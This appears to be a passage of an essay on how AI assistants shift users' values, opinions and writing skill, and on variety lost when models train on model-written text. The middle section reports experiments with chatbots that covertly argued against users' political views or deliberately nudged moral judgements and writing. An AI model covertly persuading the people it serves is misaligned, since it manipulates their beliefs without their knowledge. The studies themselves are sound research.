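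After the chat, people gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than among those who had read the fixed text, and it came mostly from values such as achievement and power. Everyone then spent about six minutes advising on the third dilemma without AI. Afterwards, the difference between the groups was between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap closed mostly because the people who had chatted moved back, although the readers' scores also rose a little.

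The advice that people wrote after chatting shared more words and meaning with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Different people's advice didn't become detectably more alike, though with 50 people per model, the experiment could have missed a modest convergence. By the third dilemma, people who had chatted differed less from each other than the readers did in how strongly they favoured some values over others. They hadn't adopted the same ranking of values, and part of the gap arose because the readers had become more varied.

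The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a bot meant to shift their moral judgements. The effect was still present two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect.

But persuasion doesn't necessarily build up with repetition. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. People may have encountered few arguments on that topic in eight weeks of ordinary use, or paid less attention when they were trying to do something else.

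The covert chatbot is the better comparison for someone editing posts with a model that has a slight political lean. But writing an argument down may affect a person more than reading it. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they later said they believed. Its lean was deliberate, so ordinary assistants may have a weaker effect.

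If ten forum members repeat one model's argument, their apparent agreement might persuade a reader more than a chatbot would, but none of these experiments tested that.

An eight-week result isn't enough to predict how people's opinions will change over several years. If opinion kept moving by 1 point every eight weeks, it would shift by 6.5 points in a year. But the shift could just as well level off, or disappear once the person used a different model. To find out, researchers would have to keep measuring people's opinions after the chatbot had stopped arguing.

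### Whether accepting AI phrasing stops a writer improving

Members of LessWrong have argued about how using AI affects writing skill. One essayist uses models as a thesaurus and for feedback but won't accept even a phrase from one when trying to express an idea, reasoning that recognizing a good sentence and producing one are different abilities. The essayist understands Russian but can't speak it, and their mother can tell good English prose from bad but can't write as well as she can judge. On this view, a writer who picks the best of three suggestions practises recognizing good sentences but gets little practice at producing them.

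The main critic replied that people can learn from a model's edits just as they can from a teacher's, and gave an example from school. The critic had to summarize an article in about 200 words, got stuck at 250, and insisted that every word was necessary. The teacher crossed out words in a couple of sentences without explaining why. The critic saw the point at once and cut the summary to about 190 words.

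The essayist conceded that examples can teach a narrow lesson, such as how to spot redundant words. But a good writer reworking a whole paragraph may change the words, order and emphasis together, and a learner can't easily infer the reasoning from the result. The essayist still guessed, without measurements, that accepting AI prose prevents at least 90% of the improvement that people who already write online could otherwise make.

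The critic's own example fits both views. They had asked Claude to improve an unclear sentence in an essay about waiting for a bus, and Claude offered three poor versions. When the critic tried to work out why they were poor, they realized that the idea itself was unclear and deleted the sentence. This suggests that comparing the versions helped the critic more than the wording did. Someone who had pasted in the first version would have learned much less.

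Experiments on other skills have had broadly similar results. Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 tutor people in mathematics by giving hints and asking questions instead of supplying solutions. After the lesson, people played Tetris for a minute and then solved two similar problems alone.

| Help during the lesson | Correct answers afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | About 42% |
| Two AI "peers" who made typical mistakes | About 48% |
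| An AI tutor | About 59% |
| The tutor and the peers | About 65% |

The tutor clearly helped compared with no lesson. This is a weak comparison, because the group without help got no feedback and moved straight on, while the others had up to five more minutes on each problem. Nearly half of the 614 people recruited failed the attention and authenticity checks. The planned analysis also failed, and the simpler tests that replaced it seem to treat each person's two answers as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Results after a one-minute delay are also weak evidence of what people will remember in a month.

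Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unrestricted access to AI encouraged people to look for answers and harmed later learning. The contrast suggests that how people use a model matters more than whether they use one. For example, a writer who uses a model to find sentences that make two claims still has to rewrite them, while a writer who asks for a finished paragraph doesn't.

This is only an analogy for writing, which has no answer key and takes years to learn. The writing experiment measured how confident people were that they could write well alone, but not how well they wrote once the assistant was gone. Those with one assistant were the least confident. But confidence is a poor measure of skill, and good feedback can lower it by showing people their weaknesses.

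A forum could run a better test by having volunteers write regularly for six months, some alone, some with a model that only comments, and some with a model that also supplies wording. Everyone would then write posts without help, both right after the six months and several months later, and readers who didn't know which group each writer was in would grade them. If the essayist is right, the group given wording would improve least. If it improved as much as the group given only comments, the result would favor the critic.

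### Models trained on model-written text

Changes in writing could also last because developers train new models on text from the web, including forum posts. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* argues that this creates a loop, in which models influence their users and the users' writing then helps train later models. The article grants that some standardization helps people communicate. It brings together evidence for separate parts of the loop but doesn't establish how strong the whole loop is.

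When models train on text written by other models, rare expressions disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears in 3 of 1,000 texts, and a model learns its frequency perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 new texts, there is about a 5% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a new model trained only on those texts could not learn it. If each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's 1,000 texts, the phrase has about a 39% chance of vanishing within five generations. Researchers call the severe form of this process *model collapse*.

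Real models learn from far more text, so chance alone would remove common expressions very slowly. The loss is faster if each model is also biased toward typical text, as post-trained models tend to be. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites five papers in which training on model-written text worsened the loss of variety.

How far the loss goes depends on how much human text remains in the mix. Let $v_t$ be the variance of the training text in round $t$, as a fraction of the variance in human text. Let $h$ be the share of human text and $s$ the fraction of variance that a model keeps when it writes. If human and model text have the same average, then

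$$v_{t+1} = h + (1-h)\,s\,v_t, \qquad v^* = \frac{h}{1-(1-h)\,s}$$

where $v^*$ is the level at which the variance settles. The next table starts from entirely human text and assumes that each model keeps 80% of the variance, a made-up figure.

| Human share of each new training set | Variance left after five rounds | Variance left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 48% | 36% |
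| 50% | 84% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% | 98% |

Complete collapse happens only if developers stop using human text altogether. Pew Research Center's figure of 10% for English-language web pages would put a simple sample of the web near the bottom row. But developers don't train on a simple sample, and they may add model-written text on purpose.

Keeping old text also slows the loss of variance. Suppose developers never add new human text, but keep everything they have and each round add as much model text as there was original text. After ten rounds, 66% of the variance remains, compared with 11% if each generation's text replaces the last. Variance still falls when old text is kept, but more and more slowly.

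Developers can also filter out AI-written text. If half the available text is AI-written, a detector that removes 90% of the AI text and 1% of the human text raises the human share from 50% to 91%. In the example, the long-run variance rises from 83% to 98%. Real filters would do less well on forum posts, especially those that mix human and AI wording.

Selecting text for quality might protect variety or reduce it. A forum whose members upvote original ideas would give the next model better training material. But if the people or programs selecting the text favor what the model already tends to write, they will reinforce those tendencies, which is partly how OpenAI's goblins spread.

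Fortier and colleagues found with their sandwich metaphor that adding a little unusual text may not be enough to offset this. Peter and colleagues tested a different remedy and found that models trained specifically on climate questions can preserve a wider range of proposed solutions. A model trained on one forum's older posts might similarly preserve that forum's ways of arguing, though it could also preserve its members' blind spots.

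These calculations all assume that human writing stays as varied as it was. If people imitate models, the human part of the training data also becomes less varied, and neither a detector nor a larger share of human text can fully make up for that. In the formula, a 10% fall in the variance of human writing lowers the long-run variance by 10%, whatever the share of human text.
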